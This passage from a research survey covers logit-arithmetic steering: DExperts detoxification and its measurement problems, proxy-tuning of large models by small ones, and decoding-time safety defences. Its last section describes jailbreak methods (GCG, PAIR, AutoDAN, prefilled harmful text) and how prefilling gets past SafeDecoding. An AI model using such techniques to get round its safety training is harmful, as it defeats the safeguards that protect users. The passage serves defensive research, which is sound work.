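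On three collections of offensive text, MARCO roughly halved the average Perspective score. The score fell from 0.272 to 0.141 for microaggressions, which are subtle slights without swear words, and from 0.578 to 0.277 for hate speech written to fool classifiers. The best competing method, which picks out toxic words with a classifier, scored nearly as well, at 0.148 and 0.293. Human raters saw a clearer difference and judged MARCO's version less toxic 2.2 times as often as the other method's.

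One example shows the limits of such rewriting. MARCO turned a complaint about "so many black people around" into one about "so many people around", which hides the prejudice but also removes any mention of the group.

Other methods have since outperformed DExperts. In *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022), 45 human raters judged a newer method's text to be less toxic and more fluent than text from DExperts and GeDi, and equally coherent.

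An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, ran DExperts and GeDi on newer base models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each method had to produce text of a requested class, such as toxic or non-toxic, and GPT-4o judged whether the output matched. On toxicity, DExperts matched the requested class 77% of the time and GeDi 53%, compared with 50% for prompting alone. A new method that adds a fixed bonus to words typical of the target class reached 78%. On politeness, DExperts with the larger model scored 69%, against 57% for prompting, but on three reading levels it did no better than chance. So the formula still works on newer models for some attributes. These figures measure how often the output matched the request, not how much toxic text DExperts would remove in ordinary use.

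DExperts did far worse when Saglam and Kalogerias tested it in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026). They also used GPT-2 Large, but with 1,199 prompts chosen because they readily lead to toxic text. They sampled three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, which means dividing the logits by 0.1 so that the most likely token is nearly always chosen.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
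|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.639 | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 0.562 | 4.2 |
| GeDi | 0.250 | 7.5 |
| RAD, strongest setting | 0.046 | 7.2 |
| TIDE | 0.003 | 5.5 |

RAD adjusts token probabilities with a trained reward model. TIDE, the new method, makes small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model until Perspective scores the continuation below 0.5. This gives TIDE an advantage, because Perspective also supplies the final score. When another classifier did the scoring, TIDE's text was still less toxic than that of the other methods at similar perplexity.

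DExperts removed three quarters of the measured toxicity in the 2021 result, but only an eighth here. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the failure of another method, SASA, to the low temperature, which leaves so little probability on alternatives that a modest adjustment cannot change the outcome. The same may apply to DExperts. If the program applied the temperature before DExperts' truncation step, the problem would be worse, since truncation might then leave only one candidate token. The harder prompts probably also contributed. Because chat systems often run at low temperatures, the 2021 figure is not a reliable guide to how DExperts would perform in them.

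Saglam and Kalogerias left DExperts and GeDi out of their tests on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 because the available versions were built for GPT-2. A practical weakness of the approach is that the expert and anti-expert must share the base model's vocabulary, so a new family of models usually needs a new pair.

### What a toxicity score measures

Most of these results depend on Perspective. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The score is the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, so a threat does not necessarily score higher than a swear word.

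Jigsaw has also changed the classifier over time, often without telling its users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. The toxicity score for the prompt "Are you developing an IoT product" had dropped from 0.78 to 0.02.

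This makes it unsafe to compare numbers from different papers. The average highest score for UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on rescoring. Comparisons within one paper were more reliable. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations that Liu and colleagues had released, the relative positions of GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts hardly changed, while DAPT scored somewhat better than before. The advantage DExperts had over its rivals in 2021 therefore did not depend on one version of the classifier.

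Even a stable classifier can misjudge toxicity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared Perspective's scores with human judgement on text from a model with 1.4 billion parameters. It tested three ways of reducing toxicity: removing toxic documents from the training data, filtering the output, and PPLM. None of these is a product of language models. The methods' average human and Perspective scores rose and fell together. But after strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. In the most heavily filtered model, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

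If the same holds for DExperts, some of the remaining 13% were false alarms, and lowering the number further would partly mean avoiding harmless words. The small human study in the DExperts paper cannot resolve this because it compared random continuations and did not check the high-scoring ones.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and describe a further problem. Researchers have used Perspective both to label training data and to grade the models trained on those labels, so a model can score well by repeating Perspective's errors. They name DExperts as an example, but its expert and anti-expert learned from human labels. A weaker objection still applies, since Jigsaw both built Perspective and released the labeled comments, and the two may contain some of the same errors about what is toxic. This overlap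 is unlikely to explain the whole result, because DAPT learned directly from Perspective's scores and did much worse than DExperts.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and the company will not help users move to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to score new text the way Liu and colleagues did. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers will still be able to compare new classifiers with Perspective on those texts.

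Some researchers have already moved to Detoxify, an open classifier; *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) and *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) both use it. Anyone can run a fixed copy, so it doesn't change without the user's knowledge. But Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent.

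### Text by and about minorities

Toxicity data can also teach a model to avoid harmless text. Annotators who do not know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are overrepresented among toxic examples. An expert and an anti-expert will learn both patterns. If a word is five times as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert, DExperts at α = 2 divides the word's odds by 25, even in a friendly sentence, unless the surrounding text changes the ratio.

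Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found this effect in GeDi, a product method. They also tested DAPT, PPLM and output filtering, but not DExperts, and used GPT-2 Medium as the base model. Their training comments came from the same competition that Liu and colleagues used. They measured each model's perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African-American English and on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English.

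The base model's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African-American versions. As Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's exponent, the ratio grew to almost 400. A few tokens with probabilities near zero can raise perplexity enormously, so this ratio does not mean that the text was 400 times worse. Human ratings are a better guide to the practical effect. More than 80% of raters found that GeDi kept to the topic less well than plain GPT-2, and raters preferred GeDi on this measure only half as often after African-American prompts as after White-aligned ones.

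The other methods had similar problems. PPLM, for instance, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on ordinary non-toxic tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biased data causes these problems, whatever the method. That reasoning also applies to DExperts, though its truncation and different formula could make the effect larger or smaller.

Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern when they filtered training data. The resulting models became worse at predicting text about women than text about men, and lost more on African-American English than on White-aligned English. They also showed that average prediction quality can hide such a bias. Suppose a filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε. Each text then keeps at least ε times its original probability, so for a text of *n* tokens the average loss per token, which is the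 logarithm of perplexity, rises by at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

A filter that rejected nine in ten texts about women could make such texts up to ten times rarer, yet it would add at most 0.023 nats per token to the loss on a text of 100 tokens, which would be hard to notice in an average. A small gap in perplexity between groups therefore does not rule out bias, although a large gap is evidence of it.

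Part of the apparent harm comes from the scorer, Perspective, which rated continuations of African-American tweets as more toxic than those of White-aligned tweets even after filtering, although human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both. Welbl and colleagues also think less biased classifiers may avoid the trade-off, and Xu and colleagues recommend better annotation, which costs more. For DExperts the extra cost might be modest, because a set of 650 toxic comments is small enough for people from the affected groups to check by hand. Liu and colleagues hoped for systems that adapt to different users' experience of language, for example by treating reclaimed slurs appropriately.

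## Can a small tuned model pass its training on to a large one, and what happens to capability?

DExperts steers a single attribute of the text. The same arithmetic can also carry over a whole course of training, such as the one that turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant. Tuning a model with 70 billion parameters is expensive, and tuning one with 7 billion is much cheaper. A developer can therefore tune the small model, compare it with its untuned version, and add the difference to the large model's logits:

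$$z = z_{\text{large, untuned}} + \big(z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}}\big)$$

The large untuned model is the base model, the small tuned model is the expert, and the small untuned model is the anti-expert. Their weights are 1, 1 and −1.

### One sum, two readings

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The probabilities below are invented but follow the same pattern.

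| Next token | Large untuned | Small untuned | Small tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Paris | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Beijing | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The small tuned model has learned to answer a question about a place with a place, but it cannot identify the right city. The large model gives Paris a much higher probability than Beijing, but it is as likely to answer with the year, "1955", as with a city. Tuning multiplied the small model's probability for "1955" by 0.04 and its probability for each city by 1.96. Applying the same factors to the large model gives Paris a probability of 0.88.

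The terms can also be grouped as the small tuned model plus the difference between the large and small untuned models. That difference represents what extra size adds. Here it multiplies the small tuned model's probability by 1.8 for Paris and by 0.2 for Beijing, which gives the same result. The first grouping treats the large model as acquiring the small one's training, while this one treats the small tuned model as acquiring the large one's knowledge. A demanding test of the method is therefore whether the combination beats the small tuned model, which takes far less compute to run alone.

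Mitchell and colleagues justify the sum by interpreting the tuned-to-untuned ratio as a reward. They take the reward from the small pair and use the large model as the reference. This is equivalent to tuning the large model only if the small pair's reward is also the right one for the large model, which the derivation cannot guarantee.

### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues called the method emulated fine-tuning and used it to study which abilities come from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, and which come from tuning. They combined 7-billion-parameter models with much larger ones from the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families. Each combination answered 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. GPT-4 judged how many factual errors the answers contained and how likely they were to satisfy a critical user.

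Combining large-scale pretraining with small-scale tuning mainly improved factual accuracy, closing nearly 70% of the accuracy gap between the small and large tuned models. The opposite combination, small-scale pretraining with large-scale tuning, mainly improved helpfulness.

These accuracy figures depend on GPT-4 as a fact-checker. In a check of 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error. Mitchell and colleagues then examined 30 of the disputed answers themselves and sided with GPT-4 on 77% of them, so the human annotators may have been less accurate than GPT-4.

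Drafting tokens ahead, as Dekoninck and colleagues did, works well here because the small tuned model usually produces the same token as the combination. Drafting eight tokens at a time raised the speed of Llama-2 70B steered by 7B models from 6 tokens per second to about 14 or 15, without changing the text. The directly tuned 70B model generated about 9 tokens per second without drafts, though it could use them too.

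### Proxy-tuning

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the same sum, which they called proxy-tuning, on standard benchmarks. For the chat tests, they steered the untuned Llama 2 70B with the chat and untuned versions of Llama 2 7B. For the other tests, they replaced the chat model with a 7B model trained on code, trivia questions or mathematics problems. The last column of the table gives the steered model's lead over the tuned 7B model as a share of the directly tuned 70B model's lead over the same 7B model. This measures how much of the benefit of tuning a larger model directly was also achieved by steering.

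| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned | 70B steered | 70B tuned | Share of the benefit from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, % toxic | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | none to gain |
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 70% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | none to gain |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 27% |
| GSM, chat expert | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 31% |
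| GSM, mathematics expert | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 49% |
| TriviaQA, trivia expert | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 95% |
| CodexEval, code expert | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 9% |
| DS-1000, code expert | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | −21% |

ToxiGen tests whether a model that is given a list of hateful statements adds another. The untuned model did so about two thirds of the time, and the steered model never did. On AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, the steered model scored within 2.4 points of the directly tuned model. On GSM, a set of grade-school word problems, its score was more than three times the untuned model's but almost 20 points below the directly tuned model's.

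Liu and colleagues report that steering closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70B models, averaged over the five chat results. That figure overstates the benefit of steering, because the tuned 7B model alone would close about 76% of the gap. An untuned model does badly on these tests largely because it does not answer in the expected way, and a small model can learn to answer that way.

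TruthfulQA asks questions that invite a common misconception. When the models wrote their own answers, the steered 70B model's answers were true more often than the directly tuned model's (92.3% against 85.8%) and informative slightly less often (92.8% against 93.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning overwrites some knowledge that steering preserves. On the multiple-choice version, however, direct tuning scored 9 points higher. Caution may explain part of the difference. When Liu and colleagues increased the strength of the steering, answers became steadily more truthful, but informativeness peaked at a strength of 0.4 and then fell. Steering also promoted phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide".

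Code was the weakest case. On CodexEval, a test of writing short Python functions, the steered 13B model solved 65.7% of the problems within ten attempts, compared with 68.9% for the 7B code expert alone and 78.6% for a directly tuned 13B model. In three of the four code comparisons, the expert alone beat the steered model. Liu and colleagues explain this with the second reading of the sum, arguing that the difference between a large and a small general-purpose model adds little to a model already specialized in code.

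On trivia, by contrast, steering captured nearly all the benefit of size, probably because the large model already had the facts and the expert only had to supply the answer format. The mathematics expert passed on its format just as reliably. Over 99% of the steered models' solutions gave the final answer after four hash signs, a convention that only the expert had learned.

Liu and colleagues compared the 13B model's probabilities before and after steering to see where steering has the most effect. In mathematics solutions, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of an equation, where the calculation is set up, and by 0.056 on the right side, where only one result is correct. They take this as evidence that tuning affects reasoning and style more than knowledge. However, the result is easy to predict from the left side, so the untuned model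 may already have given it a high probability, leaving little room for an increase.

Overall, style and refusals transfer well, as does access to facts the large model already has. Difficult skills transfer less completely, because direct tuning can build on abilities that only the large model has, and the small pair's logits cannot convey how to use them.

### Reasoning training

Since 2025, researchers have applied the method to models that reason at length. These models try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. Developers mainly produce them by tuning on solutions written by a stronger model or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training favours the attempts that end in a correct answer.

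In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) used the first kind of expert, a model with 1.5 billion parameters tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, to steer Qwen2.5-32B, which is 21 times larger. On six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the expert alone averaged 33.1%, the untuned 32B model alone averaged 35.0%, and the two together averaged 42.5%. A 32B model tuned directly on 1,000 worked examples averaged 51.7%, and one tuned on 800,000 averaged 60.2%. Steering therefore closed 45% of the gap between the untuned model and the first tuned model, and 30% of the gap between the untuned model and the second.

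On one problem about a polynomial, the expert answered 100 and the large model answered 55. The combined model identified several of its own mistakes and reached the correct answer, 15. Writing more did not have this effect by itself. When Zhang and colleagues made the large model write more by replacing the end of its answer with "Wait", the model often repeated itself.

The expert also received further training on 10,000 pairs of solutions, each with one from the expert and one from the large model, only one of which was correct. This raised the average gain over the untuned large model from 21.5% to 24.2%. The pairs covered only mathematics, and the programming score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%.

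In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied experts trained by reinforcement learning, and first measured how much this training changes a model's choices. A trained 32B model wrote solutions to 50 problems, and the untuned model's most likely token matched the one written 95.2% of the time. Many of the differences fell on words that start a check or a new approach. This helps explain why a small model's correction might suit a large one, although 5% of a 1,000-token solution is still 50 choices, any of which could determine whether the solution succeeds.

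Ouyang and colleagues then steered the untuned 32B model with pairs of 7B and 14B models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over 32 attempts except for the untuned model, which always produced its most likely token.

| Test | 32B untuned | 7B trained | 32B steered by 7B | 14B trained | 32B steered by 14B | 32B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 76.3 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
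| AMC | 52.5 | 55.9 | 58.4 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 16.4 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 |

Across six mathematics tests, steering with the 14B pair recovered 84.8% of the improvement from training the 32B model directly, and steering with the 7B pair recovered 63.4%. AIME, the hardest of these tests, followed the earlier pattern. With the 7B pair, the 32B model scored 16.4%, barely above the trained 7B model's 15.6%, while direct training reached 27.6%. Recovery was better when the logit differences of the small and large pairs pointed in similar directions. If a trained large model is available for comparison, a developer could therefore use a sample of text to estimate how well a pair will transfer.

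Steering also helped when the model had several attempts at each problem. Ouyang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, and by this measure the 32B model steered by the 14B pair equalled or beat the directly trained 32B model on all six tests. They suggest that combining models preserves a wider range of approaches.

### Training the large model on the product

In 2026, several groups began to use the difference between the two small models as a training signal for the large one. They start from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers, a teacher supplies its probabilities at each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Unlike steering, this changes the large model's weights, but only one model has to run afterwards.

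The most direct version uses the proxy-tuned distribution as the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way with a 4B expert. Its average on four sets of competition mathematics problems rose from 17.0% to 51.8%, above the expert's own 48.8%. Imitating the expert alone brought the student to 46.5%. Programming improved less, from 57.6% to 60.9%, and stayed just below the expert's 61.5%. Even adding the difference between two untuned models, a 4B and a 0.6B, raised the 8B model's mathematics average to 23.0%.

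Imitating a weaker expert can even harm the student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) began with a 7B student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and a 1.5B expert that scored 51.3%. Training the student to imitate the expert lowered its score to roughly 50%, while training it on the difference between the expert and the expert's earlier version raised its score to 63.1%. As in DExperts, dividing the expert's probabilities by those of its earlier version cancels much of what the two models share, which here includes the small model's limitations.

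*Proxy OPD* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of transfer with direct reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. On the same four competitions that Yu and colleagues used, 400 steps of direct training raised the average from 17.3% to 44.5%. Transfer from a 4B pair reached 47.5%, and transfer from an older 7B pair reached 52.5%. The tuned model in the 7B pair had learned from several datasets by several methods, so its result does not show that transfer beats direct training given the same resources.

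Transfer does not always save time. Once the small expert was trained, adapting the 8B model took about 15% as long as training it directly. But Fu and colleagues estimate that a long 4B training run, reused for four large models, would save only about 15% of the total time. Together, these figures imply that the small run takes almost three times as long as training one 8B model directly. The savings therefore depend on reusing the expert many times or finding one already trained by someone else.

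They also trained the 8B model towards a product in which the small pair's ratio is raised to an adjustable power, which sets the steering strength. For mathematics, the best power was about 0.93 with the 4B pair and 0.64 with the 1.7B pair, so the weaker pair worked best at a lower strength. When they combined skills by training one 8B model on signals from three 1.7B experts, its mathematics and programming averages rose slightly compared with training on each signal separately, but its instruction-following score fell from 45.1% to 38.8%.

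These results weaken the pattern from 2024, since mathematical skill passed from a small model to a larger one, which then outperformed the small one. One possible reason is that the large models were often only two to five times the size of the small ones, compared with ten times for Llama 2 70B. Another is that reinforcement learning seems mostly to make a model use abilities it already has, whereas the code expert was trained on a lot of new material.

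### Models with different vocabularies

Zhang and colleagues worked around the need for a shared vocabulary by pairing each token with the most similarly spelled one in the other model's vocabulary. Their Qwen expert then improved large models from three other families on MATH-500, in one case by 25.9 points. But two tokenizers often split the same word in different places, which pairing tokens can't fully correct.

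In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) convert every model to a common alphabet, the 256 bytes that computers use to store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. If each model gives a probability to every possible next byte, a program can multiply the models' probabilities for each byte as usual.

To find the next-byte probabilities after the letters "hypot", their program lists the token sequences that begin with those letters and whose last token runs past the end of them. It leaves out sequences that the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, would never produce. It then groups the remaining sequences by the byte that follows "hypot", adds up the probabilities in each group, and divides by the total:

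$$P(b \mid \text{text}) = \frac{\sum_{T\,:\,\text{next byte is } b} P(T)}{\sum_{T} P(T)}$$

Suppose three sequences remain: "hypothesis" as a single token, with probability 0.006; "hyp" followed by "othetical", with probability 0.003; and "hypot" followed by "enuse", with probability 0.001. After "hypot", the first two continue with "h" and the third with "e". The next byte is therefore "h" with probability 0.9 and "e" with probability 0.1.

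Leaving out the impossible sequences keeps the list short. For a random passage of 100 characters, listing every sequence would take around 10³⁰ tokens of computation. The pruned list needed 24.24 tokens on average, against 23.51 for ordinary use of the model. The result is exact except for the small probability a model gives to sequences its tokenizer would never produce. Generating text is still slower, because the program must choose each character separately and an average English token covers about 4.5 characters.

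Hayase and colleagues used this to steer Meta's untuned Llama 3.1 8B with a tuned and an untuned version of OLMo2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B untuned | OLMo2 1B tuned | Llama 3.1 8B steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU), the steered model did far better than either model alone. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to open-ended instructions, it only matched the small expert. The untuned model's 27.8% on MMLU is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so much of the MMLU gain probably came from learning how to answer. Multiplying byte by byte gives a somewhat different distribution from multiplying token by token, because the result depends on how finely the outcomes are divided,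 as with the rain forecasts in the first section.

### Access to token probabilities

Anyone can read all the logits of a model with public weights, such as Llama or Qwen. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, steering it depends on what the company's interface returns.

Liu and colleagues tried to update GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021, with news from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's interface showed the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, so they used multiple-choice questions and reweighted just the four answer letters. Their expert, Llama 2 7B trained further on news articles retrieved for the test questions, scored only 37.2% alone but raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain might be smaller in practice, where the articles would not be chosen to match the test.

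The interface also could not continue a partly written answer, so only one-token answers could be steered. Having only five tokens to reweight would seriously limit longer text anyway, because reweighting cannot add a token from outside the set, as with DExperts' truncation.

A provider can also let customers adjust the logits without revealing them. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's interface has a setting, logit_bias, that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. In proxy-tuning, the adjustment comes entirely from the two small models, so a customer could compute it locally and have the provider add it to the large model's logits. But the adjustment changes after every token, so each token would need a new request, and the interface would have to accept the unfinished answer each time.

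## Does mixing in a safety-tuned model stop a chat model from complying with harmful requests?

A chat model should refuse to help with a crime but fully answer a harmless question that only sounds alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. This is harder than avoiding toxic text. A model that refused every request would never comply with a harmful one, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore measure both harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

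Most chat models refuse obviously harmful requests, so many tests use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. The benchmarks in this section include direct requests (AdvBench and HEx-PHI), prompts from automated attacks (GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN), and prefilling, in which the model has to continue an answer that already begins with harmful text.

### SafeDecoding and the first few tokens

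Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *SafeDecoding* that a jailbroken model still gives refusals some probability. When an attack made "Sure" the most likely first token of Vicuna-7B's answer, "I", "Sorry" and "As" were still among the top candidates. Their method raises the probability of such tokens.

To build the safety model, they had the chat model answer 36 harmful requests, kept only the answers that GPT-4 recognized as refusals, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. When a user writes, both models rank the possible next tokens. The program moves down the two rankings together until it has found a set number of tokens that appear in both, and discards the rest. It then scores the shared tokens and rescales the scores to sum to one:

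$$p(t) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(t) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{safe}}(t) - p_{\text{base}}(t)\big)$$

The program mixes in the safety-tuned model only for the first few tokens, then the base model continues alone. An answer that starts as a refusal usually stays a refusal, and mixing for longer would take more compute and make the model too cautious.

The formula averages probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the three-token example from the first section, an equal average left "Sure" at 0.25, which would be far too high if the program sampled. But most of the later methods in this section always pick the highest-scoring token while mixing, so the refusal only has to rank first. Averaging can therefore work, but it needs a larger weight on the safety model than multiplying does. In the example, "Sorry" overtakes "Sure" at a weight of about 0.25 in an average and about 0.07 in a product.

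Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) retested SafeDecoding on Vicuna-7B in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*. Harmful compliance fell from 96% to 0% on GCG prompts, from 86% to 0% on AutoDAN and from 76% to 4% on PAIR. When the answer was prefilled with 20 tokens of harmful text, compliance stayed at 67%. SafeDecoding relies on the opening of the answer, which prefilling replaces.

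The method also lowered Vicuna's accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K from 21.5% to 10.5%. It raised Vicuna's error rate on XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them, from 14% to 25%.

### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

To resist prefilled text, the safety model must be able to return to refusing partway through an answer, and the mixing must continue past the opening. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to recover in this way and used it to steer models 6 to 12 times larger. Putting the small model into SafeDecoding's formula did not work, because a small α gave too little protection and a large one made the large model worse at mathematics.

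Their solution was to vary the mixing according to how well the two models agree. The small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the program checks them against the mixed distribution. It measures agreement by the match ratio, which is the share of tokens in each block for which it accepted the draft. Their illustration uses blocks of seven tokens. On harmless requests both models answer, so the ratio is high. On a jailbreak the large model starts to comply while the small one refuses, so the ratio falls.

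The program starts in a mode that favours usefulness, where it considers only tokens that both models rank highly and sets α to 0.3 for Llama 2. If none of the large model's top choices is in the shared set, it uses the large model's own list. When the match ratio drops below a threshold, the program switches to the union of the two models' top tokens and raises α to 0.8. A refusal that the large model ranks low can then be chosen. Wang and colleagues write the formula with probabilities, but Shen and colleagues describe it as adjusting log-probabilities, which would make it a geometric mixture.

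The table gives harmful compliance on HEx-PHI requests with 20 tokens of prefilled text, in per cent.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Large model tuned directly | Speculative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4 | 30.6 | not tested | 5.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8 | 68.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 |

The small model's safety training carried over almost completely to Llama 2 7B, and on Vicuna, mixing did better than tuning Vicuna directly. Over-refusal hardly changed. A language model judged that Llama 2 7B refused 20.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts before mixing and 20.8% after.

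Mathematics performance dropped more. The GSM8K score, which here measures word overlap with the correct solution, fell from 15.9 to 13.7 for Llama 2 7B and from 32.3 to 26.5 for the 13B model. TinyLlama is very weak at mathematics, so mixing it in lowered the more capable model's score more. Wang and colleagues also cut the time per token by 8% to 29% by having the small model draft tokens, although an undefended model could use drafts as well.

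### Dividing out a harmful model

In *SAFEINFER*, a 2025 conference paper, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then used it as an anti-expert to steer a chat model away from such answers. Their full method also adds a "safety" vector to the chat model's internal activations, but they tested the mixing step separately.

That step uses Dekoninck and colleagues' union operator, which takes the larger of two probabilities for each token. It subtracts λ times the union of the chat model and the harmful model from the chat model, with λ at 0.99. If we read this as arithmetic on logits and divide by the sum of the weights, as Dekoninck and colleagues do, the result is

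$$p(t) \;\propto\; p_{\text{chat}}(t)\,\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(t)}{p_{\text{harmful}}(t)}\Big)^{\lambda/(1-\lambda)}$$

Tokens that are more likely under the chat model than under the harmful model keep their relative probabilities. The step penalizes all others with an exponent that is 99 at λ = 0.99, so a token that is just 10% more likely under the harmful model has its weight divided by about 12,500. The step therefore works almost like a filter, which avoids the exaggerated preference among nearly clean texts that an ordinary anti-expert produces.

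The table gives harmful compliance, in per cent, with and without the mixing step.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | With mixing | Mistral 7B | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 20.0 | 1.9 | 65.0 | 22.3 |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1 | 5.5 | 59.1 | 36.4 |
| TechHazardQA | 43.0 | 8.9 | 72.4 | 50.6 |
| HarmEval | 21.6 | 1.8 | 35.1 | 34.6 |

Mixing helped Llama 2 much more than it helped Mistral, probably because dividing out harmful text only helps if the chat model can already produce a good refusal.

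Banerjee and colleagues report over-refusal rates and scores on ordinary tasks only for the full method, which changed them little. Llama 2's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 17.8% to 20.1%, and its scores fell from 22.3 to 22.1 on GSM8K and from 46.9 to 46.5 on MMLU. Mistral's over-refusal rate stayed at 5.2%.

The starting rates are somewhat doubtful. In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the same Llama 2 chat model on 100 AdvBench requests with a safety instruction and found no harmful answers. Banerjee and colleagues, who used no such instruction, found 20%. The instruction may explain part of the gap, and so may the method of judging. Banerjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether an answer raised ethical concerns, which is a broader question than whether it helps with a harmful act.

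Zhang and colleagues used a true product with a negative weight. They ran the same model with two automatically optimized prompts, one encouraging refusals and the other encouraging compliance, and subtracted α times the compliance prompt's logits from the refusal prompt's logits. Averaged over five benchmarks, harmful answers fell from 50% to 8% for a version of Llama 2 without safety training, and from 8% to 3% for Vicuna-13B. When they replaced the refusal prompt with no prompt, the Llama 2 version answered 82% of AdvBench requests harmfully so, as with Mistral, subtracting a harmful distribution did not create refusals.

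The best α was about 0.4 or 0.5, and larger values made answers less safe. The weights are 1 and −α, so as α approaches 1, their sum approaches zero and the distribution flattens. DExperts avoids this problem because its weights always add up to 1.

### AlignBeam and models from different families

Further training on medical, financial or mathematical text can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the text is harmless. A developer who wants to correct this by mixing in a safety model may not have one with a matching vocabulary. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) designed AlignBeam for this case. In their main tests, they used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the safety model to steer models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

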